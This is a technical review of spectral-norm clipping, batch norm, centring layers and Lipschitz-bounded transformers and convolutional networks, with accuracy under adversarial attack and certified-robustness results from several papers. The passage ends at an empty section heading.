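*Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers*, by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram, introduced a way to limit the convolution and batch norm jointly. Its PowerQR algorithm measures a layer's largest singular values, and FastClip lowers those that exceed a target.

### PowerQR

PowerQR extends the power iteration that Tsuzuku and colleagues used from one vector to several. On their own, these vectors would all turn towards the direction that the layer stretches most, so PowerQR makes them perpendicular again after every step. Let f be the layer, M its matrix, and X a matrix whose k columns are the current vectors. One iteration has three steps:

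1. Compute the gradient of ½‖f(X) − f(0)‖² with respect to X. Subtracting f(0) removes the bias, so the gradient equals MᵀMX.
2. Add μX, where μ is a constant, 1 by default.
3. Factor the result into a matrix Q with perpendicular columns of length 1 and an upper triangular matrix R. Q becomes the next X.

The columns of X approach the k directions that M stretches most. The diagonal entries of R approach σ² + μ, where σ is the corresponding singular value, so subtracting μ and taking square roots gives the singular values.

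The paper says the shift μ makes the method faster and more stable. The shift can keep the factoring step stable when M sends some directions to zero, but it should slow convergence. If the two largest singular values are 2 and 1, each iteration favours the leading direction by a factor of 4 without the shift and 5/2 with μ = 1.

The vectors carry over from one training step to the next, as in the method of Tsuzuku and colleagues. After ten initial iterations, one iteration per step is enough to track the largest singular value.

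PowerQR runs the actual layer and differentiates it, so the result is correct for any padding or stride. Some earlier methods compute a convolution's norm as if the image wrapped around at its edges. Their error grew sharply with the number of channels on random filters with ordinary padding.

### FastClip

The simplest way to limit a layer's norm is to divide all its weights by the same number, as Gouk and colleagues did. With a limit of 1, this turns singular values of 5, 1 and 0.5 into 1, 0.2 and 0.1. Lowering only the values above the limit gives 1, 1 and 0.5, which changes the layer much less.

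Computing all the singular values and lowering the large ones may give a set of values that no convolution has. A 1×1 kernel with one input and one output channel multiplies the whole image by a single number, so its singular values are all equal. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram prove more generally that if a convolution has wrap-around padding and one input or one output channel, all but at most two of its singular values have duplicates.

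FastClip avoids the problem by adjusting the convolution's own weights. Let v be the direction that PowerQR has found, with singular value σ, so that Mv = σu for some vector u of length 1. To reduce σ to the target c, the layer should map v to cu instead. FastClip therefore takes a gradient step on the squared error ½‖Mv − cu‖². For a dense layer, the gradient with respect to the weights is

(σ − c) · uvᵀ.

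Subtracting the correction once changes σ to c and leaves the other singular values unchanged. A convolution applies the same weights at every position of the image, so correcting one direction also affects others. For convolutions, the method needs a slightly smaller step, but the result is always a convolution.

After a clip, v no longer corresponds to the largest singular value, so PowerQR restarts from a random vector. Clipping one singular value every 100 training steps kept the norms close to the target. FastClip was the only method compared that reached a target of 1 in all four tested combinations of kernel size, padding and stride.

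The extra training time depends on how often one clips and measures. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* reports 149.6 seconds per epoch for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with clipping every 50 steps, and 141.0 seconds without it.

### How batch norm compensates

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram used PowerQR to measure how batch norm responds when FastClip limits only the convolution. They trained a small network on MNIST several times, lowering the target norm of its one convolution each time. As the target fell, the norm of the batch norm layer grew, and the norm of the two layers together fell only slightly. Batch norm's scale invariance explains most of this. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* writes this property as BN(αX) = BN(X) for every α > 0.

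The joint norm can still fall because FastClip, like a spectral penalty, also changes the filters' directions.

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with the norm of every convolution clipped to 1, the joint norm of the convolution and batch norm stayed far above 1 in some layers. Small weights can't explain this, because batch norm cancels their scale, so batch norm must have added real amplification in those layers.

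### Clipping the joint map

PowerQR and FastClip need only an affine function that they can run and differentiate, so they can treat a convolution and the batch norm after it as a single layer. This requires batch norm to use its stored statistics. If it used batch statistics instead, it would normalise the vectors that PowerQR passes through it, and the function would no longer be affine.

The joint version of FastClip sets a limit of 1 on the convolution and on the joint map, but no separate limit on batch norm. The researchers had to use much smaller steps to keep this stable, and they clipped the joint maps every 500 training steps.

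The formulas suggest a reason for the small steps. Write the joint map as DW, where D holds the channel factors and W is the convolution's matrix, and suppose that a clip changes only W. A step of size λ then changes the joint map by

−λ(σ − c) · D²uvᵀ.

With λ = 1, a channel with a factor of 10 moves a hundred times as far as it should. Its correction is stable only if λ is below 0.02, but then a channel with a factor of 1 makes less than 2% of its correction in each step.

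Batch norm can also undo a clip afterwards. Take a variant of example (b) in which the flat input has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the joint map multiplies it by 10. A clip to 1 cuts the weight from 1 to 0.1. The channel's variance then falls, and once the stored variance has caught up, the channel factor has risen from 10 to about 95. The following values assume full clips, γ = 1, ε = 10⁻⁵, and no other change to the weight:

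| Clips so far | Weight | Channel factor | Entry in the joint map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 95 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 300 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 0.0033 | 314 | 1.05 |

The entry approaches 1 only after the weight is so small that ε dominates the divisor. This probably did not happen in the ResNet-18, because its batch norm layers reached norms of only about ten times the target. More likely, γ shrank or the filters turned towards directions in which the data vary more.

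In three layers the researchers plotted, the joint norms were still approaching 1 as training went on. If a layer's batch norm has a norm of 10 and the joint norm is near 1, the product bound is almost ten times too high. The filter with the largest factor then has a length of only about 0.1, as in example (a). Joint clipping leaves this looseness in the bound but removes part of the real amplification.

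### Accuracy and resistance to attack

The main comparison uses a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. At the end of each residual block, the network halves the sum of the branch and the skip connection, so the block is 1-Lipschitz if the branch is. In every row except the first, FastClip holds the convolutions and the dense layer at 1:

| Treatment of the network | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | Carlini–Wagner (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
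| No clipping | 94.77 | 22.15 | 13.85 |
| Convolutions clipped, batch norm free | 95.28 | 24.48 | 24.31 |
| Convolutions clipped, no batch norm | 92.08 | 41.37 | 56.28 |
| Batch norm capped separately at 1 | 90.59 | 25.97 | 41.50 |
| Joint clipping | 94.63 | 25.02 | 33.77 |

These figures come from different tables of *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers*, but the attack settings match: 50 steps of PGD with size 0.02, and a Carlini–Wagner attack with its constant c set to 0.02.

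Compared with leaving batch norm unconstrained, joint clipping lowered clean accuracy by 0.65 points, while removing batch norm lowered it by 3.2 points. But joint clipping improved robustness less than removal did. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, joint clipping gained 9.5 points and removal gained 32.0. Under PGD, removal gained 16.9 points and joint clipping gained 0.5, which is smaller than the reported spread between runs of ±1.56.

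The separate cap did about as well as joint clipping under PGD and 7.7 points better under Carlini–Wagner, but its clean accuracy was four points lower. This is consistent with the plots of training accuracy, where joint clipping followed the same course as training with unconstrained batch norm, while the separate cap hindered training. For this network, removing batch norm beat the separate cap on clean accuracy and under both attacks.

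The comparison doesn't include a network without batch norm whose convolutions were left unclipped, so it is unclear how much of the 16.9-point gain from removing batch norm depends on clipping. Some of it may not, because earlier experiments found that removing batch norm makes ordinary networks harder to attack even without clipping.

Clean accuracy depends heavily on the method used to clip the convolutions. With batch norm capped at 1, the method of Gouk and colleagues reached only 27.33%. The cap alone cannot explain this, since FastClip's convolutions reached 90.59% with the same cap. Gouk and colleagues' method shrinks all of a convolution's singular values together, and batch norm can normally restore the lost scale. Their method reached 89.98% with batch norm uncapped and 19.80% without batch norm. The target of 1 was also much stricter than the limit of 4 that Gouk and colleagues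 chose for VGG19.

The two attacks sometimes rank the methods differently. Miyato and colleagues had proposed estimating a convolution's norm from its rearranged filters and dividing the weights by that estimate. With batch norm capped separately, this method had 49.94% accuracy under Carlini–Wagner, better than either version of FastClip with a limit on batch norm. Under PGD it had 17.63%, worse than the network with no clipping. In the usual form of the Carlini–Wagner attack, c sets how much weight causing a misclassification has relative to keeping the perturbation small, so accuracy at a given c does not correspond to a fixed radius. Ranking the methods by Carlini–Wagner accuracy alone would therefore be risky.

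On MNIST, removing batch norm lowered clean accuracy only slightly, from 99.41% to 99.31%, and raised accuracy under a PGD attack of size 0.1 from 47.90% to 78.50%.

### A network that needs batch norm

Deep layer aggregation (DLA) is a larger image classifier that repeatedly merges the outputs of different layers. With its default settings, it did not train without batch norm, and its accuracy stayed close to random guessing with every clipping method.

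Joint clipping compares better here. These are the CIFAR-10 results for DLA:

| Treatment of DLA | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | Carlini–Wagner (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 94.82 | 21.67 | 11.19 |
| Convolutions clipped, batch norm free | 95.53 | 22.54 | 17.14 |
| Batch norm capped separately at 1 | 89.27 | 23.40 | 39.16 |
| Joint clipping | 95.02 | 25.93 | 28.16 |

Compared with leaving batch norm unconstrained, joint clipping raised accuracy under PGD by 3.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by half a point. The separate cap again did better under Carlini–Wagner but lowered clean accuracy by more than six points.

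Limits of 1 on every layer do not make DLA 1-Lipschitz, because the researchers left its architecture unchanged and some of its modules add the outputs of two layers without halving the sum. The failure without batch norm also does not show that such networks can never train without it, since a different initialisation or learning rate might have helped.

### How close to 1 the joint norms must be

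All these figures are accuracies under attack. A certificate would need a product bound, which for the ResNet-18 with joint clipping depends heavily on how far the joint norms are from 1.

A ResNet-18 has eight residual blocks with two joint maps each, plus one joint map at the start and a dense layer at the end. If each joint map has norm a, the dense layer has norm 1 and the skip connections change nothing, the product bound is

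a · ((1 + a²)/2)⁸.

| Norm of every joint map | Product bound | Margin needed at radius 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1.1 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3,050 | 609 |
| 3 | 1.2 million | 234,000 |

Joint norms 10% too high would still leave a useful bound, but norms of 2 would not, so "approaching the target" is not enough for a certificate. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram show the joint norms for only three layers. They suggest tuning the step size, the targets and the number of steps between clips, which might bring the norms closer to the target.

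The network without batch norm was closer to being certifiable. FastClip kept the norms of its convolutions close to 1, and if every layer's norm, including the dense layer's, had been 5% above 1, the Lipschitz bound would have been about 1.6. The number of images that bound could certify depends on the margins, and the training loss did not specifically reward margins large enough for a chosen radius. The researchers reported no certified accuracy for this network either.

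### A penalty that lowered the joint norm

The penalty in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, which left out batch norm but still lowered the joint norm, uses a bound on a convolution's norm that does not depend on the size of the image. The bound treats the kernel K as a four-dimensional array, with one dimension each for output channels, input channels, height and width. The tensor norm ‖K‖σ is the largest absolute value that one can get by multiplying K along each dimension by a vector of length 1 and adding everything up. The vectors may have complex entries. For a kernel of height h and width w that moves one pixel at a time, the convolution's matrix T satisfies

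‖K‖σ ≤ ‖T‖ ≤ √(hw) · ‖K‖σ.

For a 3×3 kernel, the upper bound is at most three times the true value. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, it was 1% to 43% too high for the 3×3 convolutions.

Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba derived the bound and added its sum over all convolutions to the training loss of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The joint norm fell in every layer. Clean accuracy rose from 73.84% to 74.99% with weight decay.

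This fits with the compensation measured in the FastClip experiment, where the joint norm was also lower, but only slightly. The difference in size is hard to interpret because one experiment used a hard limit on a tiny network and the other used a penalty on a much larger one, and the joint norms are shown only in plots for both. The paper gives no attack results or certificates for either the penalty or the tensor norm bound.

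The bound could also apply directly to joint maps, because merging batch norm into a convolution gives another convolution with an ordinary kernel. Penalising the tensor norm of the merged kernel would account for batch norm with almost no extra computation, but Grishina and colleagues penalised only the original kernels.

### Use in ensembles

The limits of joint clipping affected a later project by two of the method's developers. In *LOTOS*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024) trained ensembles, groups of networks that classify an image together. They found that lowering the layers' norms made each network harder to attack, but also made an adversarial example for one network more likely to fool the others. LOTOS counters this second effect by penalising a layer for responding strongly to the direction that the matching layer of another network stretches most.

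Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues first analyzed this trade-off without batch norm, then repeated the analysis with it. They explain that joint clipping is approximate, so it would obscure the effect of the Lipschitz constant. The trade-off appeared in both cases, but LOTOS helped less with batch norm. For ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with batch norm, accuracy on adversarial examples made with separate networks rose from 35.2% with clipping alone to 36.3% with LOTOS. Without batch norm, the gain was between 4.8 and 7.3 points, depending on which network generated the examples. The researchers attribute the difference partly to less accurate clipping, which also makes the directions LOTOS relies on less accurate.

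### Certificates from joint maps

Joint clipping does not seem to have produced a certified accuracy result in 2025 or 2026. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) presents FastClip as a tool for removing the influence of chosen training data from a network, and repeats the 2024 attack results for joint clipping. The radii that Tsuzuku and colleagues certified on SVHN in 2018 remain the clearest example of certificates that use joint maps.

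Recent certified networks avoid the problem by changing the architecture. LipNeXt, by Hu and colleagues, has no normalisation layer in its blocks. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) replaces batch norm with a layer that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

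## Subtracting the mean without dividing by the spread

Batch norm subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, but only the division can enlarge a perturbation. A centring layer only subtracts the mean, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 whatever the weights and the data. However, it cannot strengthen weak channels as batch norm does.

### Why subtraction is safe

At inference, the mean is a stored number. Subtracting it shifts every input by the same amount, so the distance between any two inputs stays the same. One can also merge the stored mean into the previous layer's bias.

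Some layers instead subtract the mean of the input's own values, which changes with the input. This is also safe, because it cannot lengthen a change in the input. Any such change splits into two perpendicular parts: its average, repeated in every entry, and a remainder whose entries add up to zero. The layer removes the first part and leaves the second as it is. For example, a change of (3, 1) has an average of 2 and becomes (1, −1), so its length falls from 3.16 to 1.41. *DP-SGD Without Clipping* (2023) proves the general result. For n values, the layer has one singular value of 0 and n − 1 singular values of 1, so it discards a single direction.

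Centring also avoids the mismatch between training and inference that complicates bounds for batch norm. Batch means fluctuate during training, but subtracting them only shifts the signals, and the layer's Lipschitz constant never exceeds 1 in either mode.

Dividing by the spread can still inflate the Lipschitz constant when the mean is subtracted first. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* extends its exponential lower bound to batch norm with centring by choosing inputs whose columns already have a mean of zero. Centring leaves these inputs unchanged, so an equally small perturbation moves the outputs as far apart as it does without centring. The only extra requirement is that the batch contain more examples than channels.

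### Unequal channels

Take two channels with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, as in the earlier examples, with γ = 1 and ε ignored:

| Layer | Standard deviations afterwards | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| Batch norm | 1 and 1 | 100 |
| Batch norm divided by its constant | 0.01 and 0.01 | 1 |
| Centring | 1 and 0.01 | 1 |

Srinivas and colleagues could not train their networks with the layer in the second row. Their failure is weak evidence against centring, because centring does not rescale the strong channel.

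After centring, a later layer with large enough weights can still amplify the weak channel a hundredfold, which raises the product bound as much as batch norm would. But batch norm amplifies every weak channel automatically, including those that contribute nothing to the classification. With centring, only the weights can amplify a channel, so a penalty or limit on the weights can reduce the amplification.

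If the signals in all channels weaken equally, the certified radius does not shrink. Consider a network with orthogonal weights and the MinMax activation, which sorts pairs of values. The larger and smaller of two independent standard normal values each have a variance of 0.68. If the signals stay roughly normal, each layer followed by centring multiplies their standard deviation by 0.83, reducing it from 1 to 0.02 after 20 layers. Batch norm would keep it at 1 by multiplying the signals by 1.21 at each layer, or by 46 over all 20. This would multiply both the margin and the product bound by 46, so the certified radius would be the same.

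The scale of the scores still affects training, because the usual cross-entropy loss barely distinguishes between classes whose scores are almost equal. Dividing the scores by a temperature τ in the loss can correct this. *DP-SGD Without Clipping* tested several temperatures on CIFAR-10 with 1-Lipschitz networks. At τ = 0.01, clean accuracy was 47.4% but certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 4/255 was zero. At τ = 0.40, they were 41.6% and 29.6%. The temperature isn't part of the certificate, so it affects certified accuracy only by changing which network the training finds. These accuracies are low partly because the training added noise to protect the privacy of the training data.

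### How removing the mean helps training

Subtracting the mean can provide much of normalisation's benefit for optimisation. A ReLU turns a standard normal channel into one with a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. If 512 such channels vary independently, their means form a vector of length 9 that is the same for every image, while the standard deviation in any one direction is 0.58.

For a linear layer without a bias, trained with squared error, the loss then curves about 240 times as sharply in the direction of that shared vector as in the others. The sharpest direction limits the learning rate, which slows learning in all the others. Subtracting the means removes this imbalance without division, but it doesn't remove an imbalance between channels with different standard deviations, which can be just as large.

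*Mean Shift Rejection* (2019) attributes unstable training to a shared signal that grows from layer to layer unless something removes it. Its remedy is to start each filter with weights that average zero and correct each gradient step to keep them that way. A filter whose weights sum to zero gives the same output whether or not the mean of its inputs is subtracted first. Subtracting the average from a filter's weights also cannot increase the filter's Euclidean norm, so the constraint is compatible with a Lipschitz limit.

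The method reached higher final accuracy than any previously published method that used neither batch statistics nor normalisation. But it also learned a separate scale for each filter, as weight normalisation does, so the result does not isolate the effect of removing the mean.

### Centring layers in software

The deel-torchlip library provides 1-Lipschitz replacements for common layers. Its guide, DEEL's *Example and usage*, recommends BatchCentering in place of batch norm and LayerCentering in place of layer norm. BatchCentering subtracts means computed over the batch, LayerCentering subtracts means computed within each sample, and neither divides by a standard deviation. The guide does not compare accuracy with and without these layers.

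The choice between BatchCentering and LayerCentering can also matter for privacy. Differentially private training adds noise to the gradients to make it hard to tell whether a particular example was in the training data. The amount of noise depends on how much one example can change the gradient, and a small Lipschitz constant limits that change. *DP-SGD Without Clipping* leaves out batch norm because its running mean and variance can leak private information. BatchCentering would raise the same concern because it stores a mean computed from the training examples, whereas LayerCentering stores no statistics.

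*Self-Supervised Deep Hyperspectral Inpainting with Plug-and-Play and Deep Image Prior Models* (Li and Yaghoobi, 2025) makes a network 1-Lipschitz and replaces its batch norm with a version that only subtracts the mean, to make an iterative algorithm converge. The algorithm fills in missing pixels in hyperspectral images, which record hundreds of narrow bands of light. The network is fitted to the damaged image itself, and the algorithm applies it repeatedly. Repeated passes can diverge if one pass can enlarge the difference between two estimates, which a 1-Lipschitz network cannot do.

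The modified algorithm provably converges under mild assumptions, and it produced better reconstructions than existing learning-based methods. The comparison tested the whole algorithm, which also includes a modified denoiser, so it does not measure the effect of dropping the division. Filling in one image is also a different task from classifying unseen images.

### Mean shift in l∞-distance networks

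The l∞ norm measures a perturbation by its largest entry. A limit of 8/255 in this norm lets an attacker change every colour value of an image by 8 of its 255 steps at once, which for a CIFAR-10 image can add up to an l2 length of 1.7. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, designed a network for this norm. Its units compute a distance instead of a weighted sum:

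u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b.

If each entry of x changes by at most ε, the distance also changes by at most ε. Every unit is therefore 1-Lipschitz in the l∞ norm, and so is the whole network. The certified radius is half the margin because a perturbation of size ε can lower one score by ε and raise a rival score by ε.

Distances are never negative, so the outputs of a layer tend to have a positive mean, which can grow with depth. This changes what the units can detect. If every entry of x contains a large common offset c, the unit computes

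c + max(xᵢ − wᵢ) + b.

An ℓ∞-distance unit outputs the largest absolute difference between its inputs and its weights w, plus a bias b. When all its inputs are far above w, it responds only to entries that are high relative to w, whereas with inputs centred near zero it can also respond to low ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore shift the mean of each layer's outputs without rescaling them. At inference, the stored mean becomes part of b, so the shift makes training easier without changing what the finished network can express.

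Subtracting the current mean may be particularly useful because it compensates for changes in the size of the distances during training. Only the entry with the largest difference affects an l∞ distance, so most weights would receive no gradient. According to a summary by appliedAI, training instead starts with smoother distances, based on lp norms, and increases p over time. If 512 entries all differ by 1, their distance is 22.6 for p = 2, 2.2 for p = 8 and 1 in the l∞ norm.

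Dividing by the spread would break the guarantee whenever the spread is below 1, which is likely in a wide layer. For instance, the largest of 1,000 independent standard normal values has a standard deviation of about 0.35, and dividing by it would enlarge changes almost threefold.

Subtracting a sample's own mean, as LayerCentering does, could nearly double an l∞ perturbation, although it cannot enlarge an l2 one. Suppose one of n values rises by 1 and all the others fall by 1. The mean falls by 1 − 2/n, so after centring the first value has risen by 2 − 2/n. Subtracting a stored mean leaves the perturbation unchanged in every norm, because the stored mean does not depend on the input.

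With a small conventional network on top, the l∞-distance network reached 35.42% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, compared with 33.38% for the best earlier method. On Tiny ImageNet at radius 1/255, it reached 16.31%, compared with 15.86% for a wide residual network 33 times its size. These results do not isolate the effect of the mean shift, because training also used a special initialisation, a special form of weight decay and smoothed gradients.

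Later work points to other reasons for the network's success. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 33.30% to 40.06% with a new loss that combines cross-entropy and a clipped hinge loss. The hinge loss stops decreasing once the margin is large enough.

The l∞-distance units themselves also matter. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) studies data whose d inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose label depends only on how many are 1, such as "at least one input is 1". Some 1-Lipschitz function can certify every example at an l∞ radius of 1/2. For each such labelling rule, however, there is a dataset on which a network of norm-limited linear layers and ordinary activations cannot certify more than 1/(2d). For an MNIST digit, which has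 784 pixels, that is 0.0006. Centring would not raise this limit, because each linear layer's bias already includes a fixed shift. A two-layer l∞-distance network can represent all such functions.

### Layer norm in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image models, usually use layer norm instead of batch norm. They represent a text or an image as a list of vectors, called tokens, and normalise each token separately. With a learned gain of 1, layer norm subtracts the mean of a token's entries from each entry, then divides the result by f = √(s² + ε), where s is the standard deviation of the entries.

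The derivative has the same form as that of batch norm in training mode, with the entries of one token in place of a channel's values across the batch. As Than proves, its norm is at most

1/√(s² + ε).

With ε = 10⁻⁵, this limit is about 1 for a token whose entries have a standard deviation of 1 and 316 for a token whose entries are all equal.

A global Lipschitz constant must hold for every possible token, including those whose entries are all equal. Layer norm therefore has a constant of 316 in every network with this ε and a gain of 1, even if no token from real data has nearly equal entries. In a transformer with 12 blocks and two layer norms per block, the layer norms alone would multiply the product bound by 316²⁴, or about 10⁶⁰. Batch norm's constant can be much lower if the stored variances are large.

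A certificate for a particular input could use a much smaller Lipschitz constant for layer norm than the global one. For example, if a token has 768 entries and a standard deviation of 1, a perturbation of l2 norm 1 can lower that standard deviation by at most 1/√768, or 0.036. Layer norm's gain is then at most 1.04 throughout that region. But using this bound requires a limit on how far the earlier layers can move the token, and those layers include attention, whose sensitivity has no global limit.

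### Attention and the size of its inputs

Attention lets tokens exchange information. Each output token is a weighted average of all the tokens, and the weights depend on products between pairs of tokens. Brau and colleagues explain that these products make the derivative unbounded, so ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

A small example shows how the sensitivity grows. The input is three tokens of one number each, 0, R and −R, and all of attention's weight matrices are 1. The first token attends equally to all three, so its output is 0. A small change in that token changes its output by (2R² + 1)/3 times as much. This factor is 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100.

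Layer norm with a gain of 1 keeps the root mean square of each token's entries at or below 1, which stops attention's Lipschitz constant from growing with the size of its inputs. Replacing layer norm with centring removes one source of a large constant, but it also removes this limit on attention's inputs. A finite bound then requires restricting the size of the tokens in some other way or changing the attention formula.

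LipsFormer, which Qi and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces layer norm with CenterNorm, which centres each token without dividing by its standard deviation. In attention, it replaces the dot product of two tokens with their scaled cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them but not on their lengths. It also scales down each block's output before adding it to the block's input.

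Cosine similarity divides the tokens' query and key vectors, which attention compares, by their lengths. This division again makes the gain very large for short vectors unless an ε limits it. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, warn that the official LipsFormer code may set this ε to zero, which would rule out any finite bound. LipsFormer also does not limit the weight matrices during training, so its bound can grow even though its centring layers never enlarge their inputs.

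### Transformers trained under a Lipschitz bound

Newhouse and colleagues removed all normalisation of the signals and relied on limits on the weights instead. They started from a 145-million-parameter language model with a highly tuned training recipe and made these changes:

- They removed layer norm, the normalisation of queries and keys, and a function that squashes the final scores.
- They replaced each residual sum with ((N − 1)/N) · x + (1/N) · block(x), where N is the number of layers. If the block is 1-Lipschitz, so is the result.
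- They divided the products in attention by the dimension d instead of the usual √d. Earlier work had proved that this makes attention 1-Lipschitz in its three inputs together if those inputs have norm 1. Because all three depend on the same tokens, they also multiplied the output by 1/3.
- They rescaled the activation function so that its slope never exceeds 1.
- After every training step, they limited the norm of the word vectors to 1 and the norm of every other weight matrix to a chosen value.

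The last step either divided a matrix by its largest singular value and rescaled it, or reduced mainly the large singular values. The optimiser was Muon, whose updates have a known spectral norm, so the limits can hold throughout training.

Their bounds measure a token by the root mean square of its entries and take the largest value over all tokens, so the numbers are not directly comparable with the l2 constants of image classifiers. Accuracy is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly on internet text:

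| Model | Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline with normalisation | None | None | 39.4 | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | None | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1 | 61 |
| No normalisation | 1 | 10 | 21.2 | 14 |
| No normalisation | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5 | 292 |
| No normalisation | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5 | 160 |
| No normalisation | None | None | Training diverged | – |

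The last row shows that limits on the weights can stabilise training in place of layer norm, because the same network failed to train without them. The drawbacks depend on how tight the limits are. A bound of 10 lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points. The network with a limit of 16 matched the baseline, but it needed four times as much training text, and its bound is far too large to certify anything.

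LipsFormer also changes attention and the residual connections, so its result does not isolate the effect of CenterNorm. Its Lipschitz bound of 10¹³⁰ shows that centring alone does not keep the bound small when the weights are free to grow.

Most of the growth in these bounds seems to come from attention. Newhouse and colleagues' formula gives a block without attention a constant of at most 8 · 8/1.13, or about 57, when the weight limit is 8. If N is 12, the residual formula turns this into a factor of 5.6 per block, so 12 such blocks account for a factor of only about 10⁹ in the bound of 10¹¹⁰. The bound for attention grows faster because it also depends on how large the tokens might become, and the limit on their size rises from layer to layer once the weight norms exceed 1.

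The bounds may also be very loose. In the network with a bound of 10²⁶⁴, the largest activation over 393,000 tokens was 160, about a thousandth of the baseline's. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the model operates far from the worst case the bound must cover. But small activations on ordinary text do not rule out that some perturbation could produce a large change.

Small transformers do better. On Shakespeare's text, a three-layer network with a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy and a validation loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger published baseline. The best network in the search had a bound of about 6 and a loss of 1.20. These results show that a shallow transformer can learn this task without layer norm and with a small bound. The comparison doesn't show that the Lipschitz limit improved the model, because the baseline used a different optimiser and may have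 been poorly tuned.

Other researchers have aimed directly at certificates for transformers, whereas Newhouse and colleagues did not train theirs for a certified radius. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) cites both LipShiFT, a shift-based vision transformer from 2025, and a design with 1-Lipschitz self-attention. But in their October 2026 tutorial, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz limits in transformers more useful for stabilising training than for certification.

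## Certified networks trained without normalisation

Most classifiers certified with a Lipschitz bound leave out batch norm because it loosens the bound, as Hu and colleagues note in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*. But batch norm also keeps signals and gradients at a workable size in a deep network. To do this without batch norm, certified networks rely on residual connections, suitable initial weights and layers that preserve the length of the input vector.

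### Layers that preserve length

Training updates an early layer using the gradient of the loss, which is passed backwards through all the later layers. If each of those layers has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, it can shorten the gradient but never lengthen it, so the layers nearest the input may receive almost no gradient. Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, credit Anil and colleagues with identifying this as a key difficulty in training 1-Lipschitz networks.

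Square orthogonal weight matrices don't shorten the gradient, because all their singular values are 1 and neither the matrix nor its transpose changes the length of any vector. A ReLU would still shorten the gradient, because it blocks the gradient wherever its input is negative. If that happens in half of the channels, the gradient's squared length halves on average at each layer, and after 20 layers the gradient is about a thousandth as long. Ordinary networks can make up for this with larger weights or batch norm, but a 1-Lipschitz network can't.

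The MinMax activation only reorders pairs of values, so its derivative is a permutation matrix, which is orthogonal. A network of square orthogonal layers and MinMax activations therefore preserves the norm of gradients in the backward pass, however deep it is. Apart from the effect of biases, it also preserves the norm of signals in the forward pass, without needing batch statistics.

Orthogonal layers replace only part of what batch norm does. They preserve the length of the whole signal rather than the spread of each channel, so a weak channel can stay weak. Some of the preserved length may also come from a component that is the same for every image, which a centring layer would remove.

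### The Cayley construction

An ordinary gradient step would make an orthogonal matrix stop being orthogonal. One way round this is to train an unrestricted matrix θ and compute the orthogonal matrix from it. Trockman and Kolter did this in 2021 with the Cayley transform, which Brau and colleagues list among several such constructions. It takes two steps:

1. Compute V = θ − θᵀ. This matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that Vᵀ = −V.
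2. Compute W = (I − V)(I + V)⁻¹ and use W as the layer's weights.

W is orthogonal because it preserves the length of every vector. For any vector z, zᵀVz = 0, so Vz is perpendicular to z. By Pythagoras, (I + V)z and (I − V)z both have squared length ‖z‖² + ‖Vz‖². This is zero only if z is zero, so I + V is invertible. For any input x, let z = (I + V)⁻¹x. Then x = (I + V)z and Wx = (I − V)z, so x and Wx have the same length.

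With two channels, V has a single free number t, and W is a rotation by an angle of 2·arctan t. For t = 0.5, the rows of W are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). W stays orthogonal however gradient descent changes t.

Convolutions need an extra step, because making each small matrix in a kernel orthogonal doesn't make the convolution orthogonal. The Fourier transform splits each feature map into frequencies. If the image wraps around at its edges, a convolution multiplies the channels at each frequency by a separate matrix, with one row and one column per channel. The Cayley layer applies the Cayley transform to each of these matrices, using conjugate transposes because their entries are complex, and then converts the result back with the inverse Fourier transform. The transformed matrices preserve length, and so does the Fourier transform with suitable scaling, so the whole convolution does too.

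Cayley layers take a lot of computation and memory to train. A 16 × 16 feature map has 256 frequencies, and each training step inverts a matrix for about half of them (symmetry supplies the rest). In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) put Cayley layers into a network whose main part normally has 12 convolutional layers, but only six fitted in memory.

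### A residual block with a tight bound

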